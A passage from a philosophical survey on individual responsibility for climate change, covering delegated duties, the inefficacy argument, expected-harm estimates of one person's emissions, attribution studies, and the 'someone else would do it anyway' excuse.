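2. She should also cooperate with good efforts of this kind and not undermine them. For example, she shouldn't send in looters or do deals with them on the black market.
3. As a last resort, she might have to arm herself and go to Albany to patrol the streets. But this would make sense only if better solutions had failed or looked hopeless, and if she had a good chance of making a meaningful difference.

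Gardiner doubts that anyone would reach the third stage, because armed amateurs acting without coordination would do the job badly and sacrifice a great deal. Starting with personal behaviour would be the corresponding mistake about climate change. Gardiner sees some point in changing personal behaviour, if only to avoid making things worse, but considers political responsibility much more central. In *Paris in a Stormy Climate* (2026), Gardiner adds that most people would not leave basic security or national defence to individuals or local communities, and sees little reason to expect better results with the climate.

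The example also explains why such duties seem strange. When institutions work well, people can forget that they had the duties those institutions carry out. In a town where neighbours have always taken turns keeping watch at night, it seems reasonable to ask one of them to fill in when another misses a turn. Someone who has paid taxes for a police force all her life and never thought about burglars may find the same request outrageous. She has the same duty as the neighbours, but it feels extreme to her largely because her police used to be good.

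Gardiner thinks climate duties feel extreme for a similar reason. People in rich democracies have had wide freedom to pursue their own lives while governments dealt with shared problems. When a government fails badly at one of these problems, citizens are shocked by the responsibility left to them. An institution only has to *seem* effective to produce this reaction, so a citizen who wrongly believes that climate treaties are working may be just as shocked to learn that she must do something.

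This explanation is plausible, and it shows that a duty can feel absurd and still be real. If it is right, people who have lived with weak governments should find such duties less strange. That could be tested, but Gardiner offers no evidence on it.

The comparison with Albany is weaker in another respect. Albany had a police force that disappeared, but no institution has ever had both the task of protecting people centuries from now and the power to do it. I think Gardiner could give a good answer to the objection that a duty cannot return to citizens who never handed it over. If the duty was originally theirs and nobody took it over, they still have it.

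That answer assumes that citizens had the duty to begin with. Most people accept this in the Albany case, because they think everyone has some responsibility for their fellow citizens' safety. But a story about the police will not persuade someone who doubts that she owes anything to strangers in the distant future. We need a separate argument to show that she has a duty, because delegation only explains what happens to a duty someone already has.

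Gardiner also says that the last-resort duty depends on a good chance of making a meaningful difference. If that condition applies to patrolling Albany, it is hard to see why it shouldn't apply to writing to the governor, and one letter rarely changes anything. Gardiner grants that it is "philosophically bold and puzzling" to hold individuals responsible in this way, but he argues that climate change did not create the puzzle, since it arises in countless other cases. He is right about that, but it doesn't solve the puzzle.

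### Kingston's three questions

Kingston thinks Jamieson and Gardiner both treat "responsibility for climate change" as one question when it is three. He lists eight features that make climate change confusing and argues that none is very puzzling alone. For example, someone who booby-traps a time capsule does wrong even if nobody will open it for centuries. Uncertainty alone is no excuse either, since murdering two people if a coin lands tails is about as bad as murdering one for certain.

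Jamieson could reply that the features cause trouble only in combination. Kingston accepts that this may be true, but points out that the features make different questions difficult.

| Question | What makes it hard | A familiar problem that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| How much must humanity do? | Most victims are remote, the causal chain is complex, nobody intends the harm, and its extent is uncertain | Nuclear waste |
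| Who should ideally do it? | There is no single culprit, emitters live in very different circumstances, and some past emitters are dead or could not have known | The Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer |
| What does each owe when others fail? | One person's restraint will probably be futile | Campaigns against slavery and for women's rights |

The table shows the problems with the two stories. Losing bicycles isn't very serious, so Case 6 makes it look as though humanity need not do much. George's fireworks are frivolous and dangerous, so his story makes the required effort look enormous. The story also puts everyone who causes the harm on one side of the river, which makes it much easier to decide who should do what. That leaves only the third question, which Gardiner's account of delegated responsibility addresses.

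Which question is hardest also depends on a philosopher's moral theory. A consequentialist can say that humanity should do whatever produces the best results, and that whoever will do the work most effectively should do it. The third question is harder for her, because acting alone may produce no good results. Someone who bases morality on rights can more easily tell an individual to act when others don't, but she struggles with the first question, because the policies that seem to violate future people's rights also affect which people will exist.

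The division is also useful against Jamieson's own proposal. Jamieson suggests that we think of climate change as a failure to respect nature, which would make the wrong more immediate because the atmosphere is all around us. Kingston replies that this helps with the first question at most. Suppose a fairly well-off person in a poor country and a poor person in a rich country emit the same amount. If we told them both to respect nature, we still wouldn't know whether they should make equal cuts, or what either should do if everyone else ignores the advice.

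Precedents for individual features of climate change don't guarantee that we can solve the whole problem. The ozone treaty is probably the weakest precedent. Kingston himself cites Scott Barrett's argument that it is a poor model for sharing the burden of climate change, because a similar agreement on greenhouse gases would be harder to enforce. Nuclear waste is a better comparison because it combines remote victims, a complex causal chain, unintended harm and uncertainty, yet people readily see it as a moral problem. This counts strongly against the idea that our existing concepts can't deal with climate change because it combines these features.

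But I think Kingston treats the futility of individual action too narrowly, as a problem that arises when others fail to do their part. It can also arise when they succeed. Suppose all the other motorists have switched to the bus and emissions have fallen to a safe level. The commuter could now drive to work every day and, as far as anyone can tell, nobody would be worse off. A fair plan may assign her a share of the effort, but we would still need to explain why it matters that she does it.

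### Do we need new concepts?

Francis (2020), in *Responsibility for Climate Change*, separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is the psychological claim that people find it hard to get upset about an invisible gas that builds up slowly. The second is that we lack the moral concepts to say what is wrong. Francis gives the example of a company that inflates its share price by publishing false accounts. Our distant ancestors could not have spotted this fraud, but they would probably have recognised it as wrong once someone had explained shares and accounts to them, even though evolution had not prepared them for it.

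The psychological claim holds up fairly well against Gardiner's criticisms, and it fits Scheffler's observation that remote effects feel less weighty. The conceptual claim holds up less well, because by ordinary moral standards it is already wrong to knowingly expose others to serious danger for small benefits, even when the victims are far away. But those standards don't make it clear how to judge one contributor whose own act seems to change nothing.

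The two philosophers also disagree less than their slogans suggest. Gardiner agrees with Jamieson that a solution will probably require new moral norms and concepts, and writes in 2026 that cases like climate change challenge conventional theories and concepts as well as institutions. Jamieson (2015), in *Responsibility and Climate Change*, no longer looks for one correct account of responsibility. He thinks people construct ideas of responsibility for practical purposes, and that those who care about the climate should shape one that motivates action.

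Jamieson compares this with the campaign against slave-grown sugar. In a 1791 pamphlet, William Fox told British readers that for every pound of sugar they used, they could consider themselves to be eating two ounces of human flesh. Jamieson takes such appeals as attempts to make people accept that they were helping to cause slavery. But Fox did not need a new concept of wrongdoing, because he likened using sugar to cannibalism, which his readers already found horrifying.

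Jamieson's own suggestion is *intervention-responsibility*, which an agent has for a bad state of affairs if the agent could significantly reduce it without excessive cost. The idea is forward-looking and applies most clearly to governments and large companies. Jamieson cites Richard Heede's finding that 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement account for 63 per cent of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions between 1854 and 2010. Their customers burned most of the fuel, but many of these companies have also paid for misinformation and lobbied for policies that favour fossil fuels, so it would be odd to say that they bear no responsibility.

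The commuter doesn't fit the definition well, because she cannot significantly reduce climate change by leaving her car at home. Jamieson thinks individuals matter mainly because of the signals they send. When customers choose to pay more for green energy, politicians find it easier to raise the price of dirty energy. But these signals have the same problem as the commuter's car, because a politician is unlikely to notice one extra customer.

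## Does one person's contribution do any harm?

Jamieson assumes that leaving one car at home does almost nothing for the climate. Premise 2 of the inefficacy argument is the stronger claim that one trip makes no difference to the harm and has no appreciable chance of making one. Several philosophers have defended this premise, and others think a fairly simple calculation refutes it.

### The Sunday drive

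Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, asks whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling SUV on a sunny Sunday afternoon just for fun. He picks a pointless trip because if that isn't wrong, neither is driving to work. He goes through a series of moral principles and finds no defensible one that obliges individuals to cut their emissions. In his view, a principle against causing harm doesn't rule out the drive, because global warming will be just as bad if he stays at home. He compares the drive to pouring a jug of water into a river that is already flooding. According to a university teaching outline, *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (=SA)*, he still accepts that it is morally better not to waste petrol and that people who hold back deserve praise.

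Vance calculates in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong* that a drive that burns a gallon of petrol increases the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere by roughly the same proportion as one drop from an eye-dropper would increase a flood. The flood would be one metre deep and cover forty times the area of Vatican City. Vance thinks the drive is wrong for other reasons, but finds it very hard to believe that its emissions hurt anyone.

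Johnson (2003), in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, makes a similar claim about shared resources in general. When herders overgraze a common pasture, no single herd is large enough to ruin it, so Johnson concludes that each herder's use is harmless and only the total does damage. This reasoning doesn't excuse a murderer who points out that other murders will happen anyway, because each murder has its own victim. It also doesn't excuse a poisoner who gives a series of individually harmless doses, because the poisoner, unlike a herder, controls the total.

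Johnson's own figures make it hard to accept that one extra sheep does negligible damage. He assumes that the sheep is worth 1 to its owner, and that removing it is worth only 1/X to her, where X is the number of animals on the pasture. This explains why a selfish herder keeps her sheep. But suppose there are 100 herders with one sheep each. If one of them removes her sheep, each of the 100 gains 1/100, for a total of 1. The sheep was doing as much damage as it was worth, and the damage only looks negligible because Johnson counts one herder's share of it. He may mean that the sheep would be harmless if it had the pasture to itself, which is true, but it shares the pasture with 99 others. Avram Hiller made the same point about cars in 2011, arguing that the effect of a drive in a world without other emissions tells us very little about its effect in ours.

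Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) offer a different defence in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* They hold that nobody is morally required to give up reasonable amounts of emissions, even when the only purpose is enjoyment. They think climate harm is *emergent*, meaning that large quantities of greenhouse gas cause it but the small amounts that make them up do not, just as a puddle of oil is slimy although no single molecule of oil is even slightly slimy. They also argue that if a drive did push the climate over some threshold, other people's emissions would otherwise have done so a fraction of a second later.

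### A small chance of a large harm

Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan have each defended the standard reply, which is that a contribution can be harmless nearly every time and still not be worth the risk. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more factory-farmed chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases have no effect on the farm, but every 25th purchase triggers an order, and 25 more chickens are raised in misery. A shopper who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order.

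1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

The *expected harm* of an act is the sum of its possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. Here it is the same as if every purchase caused exactly one more chicken to suffer. Larger orders don't change this. If the butcher ordered 10,000 birds at a time, the chance of a purchase triggering an order would fall to 1 in 10,000, but 10,000 more chickens would suffer if it did.

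Norcross applies this to the whole industry. He supposes that American farms cut production only when another 10,000 people stop eating chicken, and that each person eats 25 chickens a year. A new vegetarian then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 chickens a year, so on average she spares 25, the number she would have eaten. Kagan thought the same reasoning would solve collective action problems in general, because the difference one person might make is large enough to make up for the small chance of making it.

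### Slack in the supply chain

The calculation assumes that the shopper has no idea how close the butcher is to placing an order. Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people often know enough that their chance of triggering an order is much smaller.

His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month. He has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000, and he sells the rest to a neighbour as fuel. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. For one purchase to have an expected effect of one extra shirt, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the 18,001st sale. The real chance is far lower, because sales have never come close to 18,000. If monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, about 95 per cent of months fall in the usual range. The chance that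 a given purchase is decisive is then about 1 in 80 billion, and its expected effect is 0.00000006 of a shirt.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar buffers. Shops send out-of-date meat to dog-food plants. Ranchers who own their land tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford to feed, and those who lease grazing land from the government graze as many as their permits allow. A one-cent change in the price of beef would hardly alter the size of their herds.

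This shows that the expected effect of a purchase can differ from the average effect, but it doesn't show that the expected effect is usually close to zero. In the T-shirt case, a thousand extra customers would change nothing either. Richard Yetter Chappell makes this point in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020). If buffers absorb one person's boycott, they may absorb the whole group's, and then the group has no reason to boycott. The inefficacy problem arises only where enough people acting together *would* make a difference.

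A seller's buffer can also rise and fall with sales. Suppose Richard instead prints a quarter more shirts than he sold the month before, rounded to the nearest thousand. He still wastes thousands of shirts. But a customer can't tell how close last month's sales were to the point where the rounding changes, so she has a 1.25 in 1,000 chance of causing another thousand shirts. Her expected effect is 1.25 shirts, slightly more than the one she bought. So Kagan's calculation fails when a buyer can know that she is far from any point at which the seller would change his order, not simply when the seller wastes stock. Whether she can know this depends on how particular businesses work.

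Driving is different because the exhaust goes directly into the air, whereas a chicken purchase affects production through a wholesaler. Taking a flight is more like buying a chicken. The plane leaves with or without the extra passenger, who increases emissions mainly by adding to the demand that leads the airline to schedule more flights.

### From the exhaust pipe to the flood

Even if one person's emissions add carbon dioxide to the air, they may not hurt anybody. Cullity (2019), in *Climate harms*, considers what a graph of harm against emissions might look like. It cannot be smooth, since some of the harms are deaths, which can't be divided into fractions. It may be a staircase, on which most emissions do nothing and a few bring about an extra storm or epidemic. Or it may jump up and down unpredictably, because weather is chaotic, but with more jumps towards harm than away from it. Cullity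 thinks we don't need to know which, because a driver has to consider expected harm either way. Similarly, someone who dumps toxic waste near a town is hardly excused by the fact that it may well hurt nobody.

Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong's point about timing is a problem for this reply. The world emits about 36 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and an average American emits about 16. If one American emitted nothing for a year, the world would reach each later level of total emissions about a seventieth of a second later. Skipping a drive that burns a gallon of petrol would avoid about 9 kilograms of emissions and delay each level by about eight millionths of a second. It is hard to see how such a short delay could save anybody.

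John Broome answers that in a chaotic atmosphere even a tiny delay can change where a typhoon forms. *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* (Bakshi 2023) quotes him as expecting the world's weather in a few decades to be "entirely different" if you go for a drive. But Nefsky points out that such changes are as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause one, so they cancel out. Broome himself says that a drive is about as likely to do good as harm. The argument from chaos may show that a drive will affect people's lives, but it doesn't show that the drive will make them worse on average.

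A better answer is that the world may one day stop adding carbon dioxide to the air. The final total of emissions will then be 9 kilograms lower if our driver stays at home, provided nobody else emits more as a result. Nefsky accepts that a drive could make a difference if emissions peaked just as they crossed a threshold, but she considers that coincidence highly unlikely. She is right, but the expected-harm reply assumes only a tiny chance. Suppose there is a threshold at every million tonnes, and crossing each one kills 200 people. The chance that 9 kilograms will decide whether the world crosses its last threshold is 9 in a billion. Multiplying that by 200 deaths gives about two millionths of a death, the same result as dividing the deaths evenly among the tonnes. The objection about timing works only if emissions never stop, or if something fixes the final total, such as a cap that lets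 other people use whatever the driver saves.

Even a short delay may be worth something. In the working paper *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*, Budolfson imagines an asteroid that will destroy the Earth unless everyone travels to Kansas and fires a ray gun at it. Most people won't go, but each person who does will delay the end by a thousandth of a second. Budolfson thinks nobody has to give up a week of their remaining time for such a trivial benefit. But one person's shot would give eight billion people a thousandth of a second each, or about 93 days of life in total. Whether those 93 days are trivial depends on whether benefits too small for anyone to notice can add up. Budolfson's argument covers only real sacrifices. He says it doesn't excuse wasteful emissions, so it doesn't justify a Sunday drive.

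### Can a drop be too small to count?

Parfit invented Drops of Water to raise this question. He thought each pint relieves the thirsty men, although none of them can feel the difference. In a companion case, a thousand torturers each turn a dial by one notch. The victim can't feel any single notch, but a thousand of them cause severe pain. Many people find Parfit's answer odd, because a pain seems only as bad as it feels.

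In a 2011 paper, Nefsky argued that the boundaries between degrees of thirst are vague. There is no exact point at which a man goes from terribly thirsty to a little less thirsty, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which he becomes bald. So no single pint of water can move him from one condition to the other, although ten thousand pints plainly do. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong apply this view to driving, and compare a single drive to pulling one hair from somebody's head.

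The usual reply treats this as a *sorites*, the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, even though removing them all leaves nothing. If no single pint reduced the men's suffering, ten thousand pints could not reduce it either, so at least one pint must help. Kagan gave the argument a practical form, in which the torture victim is asked after each notch how much it hurts. She says "not at all" at the start and "unbearably" at the end, so her answer has to change at some notch.

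Nefsky can fairly object to Kagan's test that a changed answer may show only that the victim was wavering between two words. But if it is merely unclear *which* pint helps, nobody about to pour can be sure that hers won't. In 2018, Zach Barnett also argued that tiny contributions must sometimes matter. His cases don't move through a series of small steps, so vagueness cannot block his argument in the same way.

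For climate change, the most useful reply comes from Chappell's *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020). Whether an engine seizes up is a physical matter, unlike whether a man is bald, which is vague because nobody has specified how few hairs a bald man may have. If a machine tested an engine with one molecule of oil, then two, then three, at some number the engine would keep running for the first time. Emergent properties can also depend on a single addition. Chappell cites research that found it takes at least 275 water molecules to form the crystal structure of ice, so the 275th makes the difference even though no molecule is icy alone.

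This seems right about a flood wall that holds or breaks, or a child who does or doesn't catch cholera. Vagueness is more of a problem for gradual harms, such as Broome's example of people who have to work harder to get water as water tables sink. Nefsky doubts that a single drive makes any such burden worse, and says that raising the sea by a trillionth of a metre might not matter to anyone. But a slightly higher sea makes it slightly more likely that a storm will top a particular wall, so gradual changes often lead to sudden harms.

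### How much harm?

Most attempts to measure the harm from one person's emissions estimate the total harm and multiply it by that person's share. John Nolt did this in 2011 for the lifetime emissions of an average American. He put the share at about one two-billionth and supposed that four billion people would suffer serious harm or die over the next thousand years. On these figures, the average American seriously harms or kills two people. Cullity objects that Nolt gives no argument for the number of victims, and tries to build a better estimate from the deaths that climate change was already causing.

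1. Health researchers estimated 150,000 climate deaths in 2000 and 300,000 in 2010.
2. If carbon dioxide settles at 470 parts per million, warming should settle at about 1.8°C, and deaths at about 540,000 a year.
3. Over a thousand years, that makes 540 million deaths.
4. One two-billionth of this is about a quarter of a death. The same method gives 290 other serious effects, such as a lost livelihood or a need for emergency aid.

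The second step assumes that the world warmed by 0.5°C between 2000 and 2010. The real trend was closer to 0.2°C, and using that figure would raise the estimate. The third step assumes that people will go on dying at the same rate for a thousand years without protecting themselves. Cullity makes this assumption deliberately, because someone who creates a threat cannot take credit for what others may do to escape it. The result therefore measures the danger a person imposes and is not a forecast of deaths.

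In 2021, Daniel Bressler estimated how many people one extra tonne of carbon dioxide would kill. Using a model in which the world warms by 4.1°C by 2100, Bressler found one additional death this century for every 4,434 tonnes emitted in 2020, about as much as three and a half average Americans emit in their lives. The estimate is very uncertain and counts only deaths from heat and cold. In 2023, Joshua Pearce and Richard Parncutt proposed a similar rule of thumb of one death for every 1,000 tonnes of carbon burned, or about 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

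Broome (2024), in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, summarises his 2021 estimate, which counts years of life lost instead of deaths.

| Estimate | Harm from one person's lifetime emissions | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Nolt | Two people seriously harmed or killed | Four billion victims over 1,000 years |
| Cullity | A quarter of a death and 290 other serious effects | 1.8°C of warming, with a constant death rate for 1,000 years |
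| Bressler | 0.29 of a death by 2100 | 4.1°C of warming by 2100; counts only heat and cold |
| Broome, weak response to climate change | Six or seven years of life | Counts only shortened lives |
| Broome, moderately strong response | About half a year of life | Counts only shortened lives |

The first two rows come from multiplying a share by a guess about the next thousand years, so they deserve less confidence than the rest. The last two differ by a factor of about thirteen, even though the person emits the same amount in both, because the harm her emissions do depends heavily on what everybody else does about climate change.

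The estimated harm is much smaller over shorter periods. By Bressler's figures, an average American's emissions in a year cause about 1/280 of a death, and a drive that burns a gallon of petrol causes about 1/500,000. If we spread Broome's range evenly over a lifetime's emissions of about 1,270 tonnes, the drive shortens somebody's life by 2 to 25 minutes. Starting from Nolt's estimate, Hiller compared a Sunday drive to ruining someone's afternoon.

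Broome measures the expected harm of a drive by the *social cost of carbon*, the estimated damage, in money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put this at about $190, so the drive costs other people about $1.70. Broome criticises the agency for valuing lives by what people are willing to pay to protect them, without adjusting for differences in wealth. That makes the deaths of poor people count for less, and many of the victims of climate change are poor.

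### Does expected harm make the drive wrong?

A harm of $1.70, or of a few minutes of a stranger's life, is a reason not to drive for fun, but it may not be a decisive one. Nefsky argues that the expected-harm approach gives the wrong verdicts however large the expected harm is. Suppose Ms Lavish heats an indoor swimming pool, flies off for weekends and takes her SUV out every Sunday for pleasure, while Ms Green lives in a tiny flat, cycles nearly everywhere and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. Suppose also that one of Ms Green's drives emits as much as one of Ms Lavish's, and that they enjoy them equally. The expected harms and benefits are then the same, so the approach implies that either both drives are wrong or neither is. Yet most people would criticise Ms Lavish but not Ms Green.

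Someone who relies on expected harm could answer that we are really judging how the two women live, and that Ms Lavish does far more harm in a year. That explains why we think worse of her, but not why Ms Green may take her trip if Ms Lavish may not take an identical one.

Bakshi also objects that breathing releases carbon dioxide and disturbs the atmosphere, so Broome's approach seems to imply that we should skip a breath whenever we comfortably can. This objection is weaker because the carbon we breathe out comes from plants that recently took it from the air, so breathing adds almost nothing in the long run. Bakshi says Broome can't use this reply because Broome cares only about expected harm. But the reply does concern expected harm, since the social cost of carbon measures the damage from lasting additions of carbon to the air, and breathing adds almost none.

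Cullity raises a more serious difficulty with an example about noise. Psychologists have found that noise makes aggressive people more likely to be violent, so anyone who makes a racket in a city has some tiny chance of setting off an assault. If an assault happens, the attacker is mainly responsible, and it seems unreasonable to demand much of everyone who added to the noise. Climate harms also depend on other people's choices. Governments could still act, and poverty leaves some people far more exposed than others. Cullity concludes that a driver is less responsible for the resulting harm than someone who dumps toxic waste, and that expected harm alone doesn't clearly make it wrong to emit.

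*Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality* calls it fraught to apply expected value theory to climate change, which can mean multiplying a person's tiny share of emissions by an enormous total harm. Some decision theorists would go further and ignore extremely small probabilities. But if billions of people followed that rule, each could ignore her own small chance of causing a disaster even though together they made it very likely.

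### Tracing heat damage to companies

*Attribution* studies compare the real world with a simulated one in which some emissions never happened. In 2025, Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin used this method on individual fossil fuel producers. They removed one company's emissions from a climate model, calculated how much cooler the hottest days would have been in each region, and estimated the economic cost of the extra heat. They attributed $28 trillion in losses between 1991 and 2020 to 111 producers, and between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion to Chevron alone.

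In the same year, Yann Quilcaille and colleagues examined 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 and found that 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement accounted for about half the increase in the heatwaves' intensity since pre-industrial times. Depending on the producer, its emissions alone were enough to make possible 16 to 53 heatwaves that would otherwise have been virtually impossible.

These results make it hard for a large company to claim that the effect of its products can't be separated from everyone else's. We can infer much less from them about a single driver, because Chevron's fuels have released tens of billions of tonnes of greenhouse gas, tens of millions of times what one American emits in a lifetime. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong could accept every figure in both studies, because they agree that large quantities do harm. Researchers could run the same models without one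 driver's emissions, but the result would mostly reflect how the models handle very small changes, and natural variation in the weather would make it impossible to check by measurement.

In 2025, Sarah Schöngart and colleagues used similar methods on large groups of people and attributed about two-thirds of the warming since 1990 to the richest tenth of the world's population. Neither kind of study assigns shares of blame. Chevron's total includes petrol that its customers burned, so the same tonne of emissions can count towards both the company's total and a driver's.

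### Where this leaves the inefficacy argument

Premise 2 looks false for a lifetime of high emissions, and probably for a year of them. An expected harm of a quarter of a death is appreciable, and would still be if the true figure were several times smaller. For a single drive, the premise may be literally true, because most people would not call a chance of a few in a billion appreciable. But premise 3 is then doubtful. According to that premise, refraining from such an act does nothing to help prevent the harm, yet staying at home removes a very small risk of a very large harm.

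The premise is more secure for some purchases. If a shopper knows that the seller has plenty of slack and is far from changing his orders, buying one more shirt or chicken may have no effect worth considering. The premise is also more secure when someone else will do whatever she declines to do. The estimates for driving assume that nobody else burns the petrol she saves, but George the chemist can't assume that his job will stay unfilled if he turns it down.

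## Does it matter that someone else would do it anyway?

George can't plead, as the commuter does, that his contribution is too small to matter. His excuse would be replacement.

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism and Bernard Williams criticizes it. Williams describes George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work, partly because his health is poor. His wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such research. The older man isn't keen on it either, but points out that if George refuses, the job will go to a chemist with no such scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

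### What Williams concluded

A utilitarian, who thinks we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer for George, and objected even more to how obvious utilitarians must find it.

Williams blamed the idea of *negative responsibility*, according to which we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. On that view, if George refuses, he is responsible for the extra harm his more zealous rival does. Williams thought each person is specially responsible for her own actions, and connected this with *integrity*, which means roughly living by the convictions that make you who you are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he tried in much of his work to stop moral theory from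 alienating people from their deepest values. George's opposition to chemical warfare is hardly a conviction if he must drop it whenever other people's plans would make the outcome better if he did.

Williams thought integrity could be outweighed. In a companion case, Jim can shoot one captive or let someone else shoot twenty, and Williams thought Jim should probably shoot the one.

One could object that George presumably opposes chemical weapons because of what they do to people, so his own conviction might favour taking the job and working slowly. But wanting nobody to make such weapons is different from refusing to make them yourself. A pacifist refuses to fight even though he knows the army may find a keener soldier. A more serious problem is that a chemist who believed passionately in nerve gas could have integrity too, so integrity helps explain what George would lose by taking the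 job but not why the research is wrong.

### Why expected harm doesn't help

Venkatesh's doctoral thesis, *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, defends utilitarianism against the integrity objection, but Venkatesh still thinks George's case is a problem for act-consequentialists. They can't solve it by appealing to expected harm, as they do with the chicken shopper's small chance of triggering an order. Whoever takes George's job is certain to set the research going, but Venkatesh points out that somebody was already certain to take it, so George's acceptance makes no expected difference, however terrible the weapons are.

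Emissions can work the same way. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, a government issues a fixed number of permits to emit carbon dioxide, and companies buy and sell them. The European Union's scheme covers flights within Europe. If enough passengers stay at home for an airline to cancel a flight, the airline needs fewer permits, and a steelworks can buy the spare ones and emit the same amount. Venkatesh notes that some environmentalists buy permits and never use them, which lowers total emissions as long as the government doesn't issue more.

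In the clothing trade, competition stops manufacturers from treating workers better, and it also affects the multinational companies at the top of the supply chain. If one of them paid its suppliers more, a competitor could undercut it. But this assumes very tight competition, and a brand with loyal customers could probably pay somewhat more.

### How much harm does a refusal avoid?

Few people can be certain that someone will replace them. Suppose an act would do an amount of harm *H*, and the probability that an equivalent substitute appears is *p*. Then:

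harm avoided by refusing = H × (1 − p)

If George's research would lead to 100 deaths and there is a 90 per cent chance that an equally good chemist takes the job, his refusal saves 10 lives on average. If the substitute would be better or worse at the work, and so do a different amount of harm *S*, George's refusal prevents *H* − (*p* × *S*) on average, where *H* is the harm George would do and *p* is the chance that he is replaced.

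| Who would replace George | Probability | Deaths the substitute would cause | Deaths George avoids by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equal, for certain | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| An equal, probably | 90% | 100 | 10 |
| A less able chemist, probably | 90% | 70 | 37 |
| A more zealous chemist, probably | 90% | 120 | −8 |

The last row is closest to Williams's story, and in that row George's refusal makes things worse. But even a small chance that the job stays empty strengthens the case for refusing. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the rival takes the job, refusing does more harm than good only if the rival would be more than 11 per cent deadlier than George. Venkatesh adds that George's need for a salary counts in favour of taking the job.

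Markets usually replace only part of what a person gives up. If the commuter buys one litre less petrol, the price falls very slightly, so other drivers buy a little more and oil companies produce a little less. If buyers and sellers respond equally strongly to the price, total consumption falls by half a litre. The expected damage she prevents by skipping a drive would then fall from about $1.70 to 85 cents. She would prevent nothing only if the companies sold the same amount of oil at any price. Venkatesh thinks full replacement of emissions is unlikely, because many emissions need no permit and some fossil fuel may stay in the ground.

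### Is the excuse true?

George knows that a rival will take the job if he refuses, because Williams wrote the story that way. In real life, people who say "someone else would do it" are often guessing, or repeating what they heard from someone who, like the older chemist, wants them to accept.

People who think someone else would take the job could check how many others can do the work and how long similar posts stay empty. Employers usually offer a job first to the person they think will do it best, so a substitute is likely to be somewhat less useful to them. The substitute also gives up whatever they would otherwise have done. If George's rival leaves another weapons laboratory to take the post, that laboratory loses a chemist.

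Still, the excuse is sometimes true. In the mouse experiment, students in groups of eight who expected someone else to take the money were right.

Even if someone else would do it anyway, that may not be a good enough excuse. Suppose a gangster pays a man to kill a witness, and the man knows that the gangster has a second killer ready. The witness will die either way, but hardly anyone would excuse the man who shoots him. We seem to have a duty not to murder that goes beyond our duty to prevent murders. It is less clear that this reasoning applies to George, who would not be killing anyone himself. Those who use this reply need to explain why it is also wrong to help other people do wrong. They also have to accept that refusing to do wrong can lead to more deaths, as it would if Jim refused to shoot.

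Chappell takes the consequentialist side in *When is inefficacy objectionable*. If everyone else is certain to cause the harm whatever I do, Chappell sees no point in pretending to cooperate with them. In Chappell's view, they are to blame, and a moral theory that excuses me is not mistaken. This answer is reasonable when the others can't be persuaded, but less so when each of them is making the same excuse.

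### Refusing together

*What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)* (Pinkert 2015) gives an example of people who excuse one another in this way. Ann and Ben own factories on opposite banks of a river, each with 100 workers. A fishing community of 100 people lives downstream. The waste from either factory alone can kill all the fish. A factory that produces cleanly while the other pollutes can't compete and has to close. The table shows how many people keep their livelihoods.

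| | Ben produces cleanly | Ben pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ann produces cleanly | 300 | 100 |
| Ann pollutes | 100 | 200 |

If Ann knows that Ben will pollute whatever she does, she saves 100 more livelihoods by polluting too. The same is true of Ben if he knows that Ann will pollute. Each does the best thing available, and together they ruin the fishing community for nothing.

Pinkert accepts that Ann and Ben are each right to pollute in these circumstances, but still faults them because each would pollute even if the other stopped. A good person does what is best given how others behave, and is also ready to act differently if others do. If only Ben is stubborn in this way, Ann still has to pollute to protect her workers, but Pinkert does not fault her.

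But if Ann is unsure what Ben will do, then by the numbers in the table, she should produce cleanly whenever she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that he will. So Ben only has to make it reasonably believable that he is trustworthy, and a conversation might be enough.

Pinkert applies this to arms dealers. A rich warlord wants a fixed number of weapons for child soldiers and will pay almost any price, so if one dealer refuses to sell, another will sell them instead. Pinkert does not say that a dealer acts wrongly by offering weapons when the others are offering far more than the warlord needs. But on Pinkert's view, the dealer should be willing to stop if enough others did, and she should tell them so. She could sign a contract that binds her only once a certain number of dealers have signed or, most simply, refuse to sell now. Pinkert admits to merely stipulating this duty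 to tell the others, and concedes that refusing may be a costly gesture if they aren't interested.

Forcehimes and Semrau (2015), in *The Difference We Make*, call Pinkert's proposal "a defective solution to a nonproblem". They think its two demands can conflict, because doing what is best now may damage the character a person needs later. For example, someone who kills one child to save nineteen others may become callous. They also ask how Ann and Ben became so stubborn. Either can excuse their own stubbornness by pointing to the other's, but they can't both do so without arguing in a circle. If one of them made a bad choice earlier, ordinary consequentialism can already count that choice as wrong.

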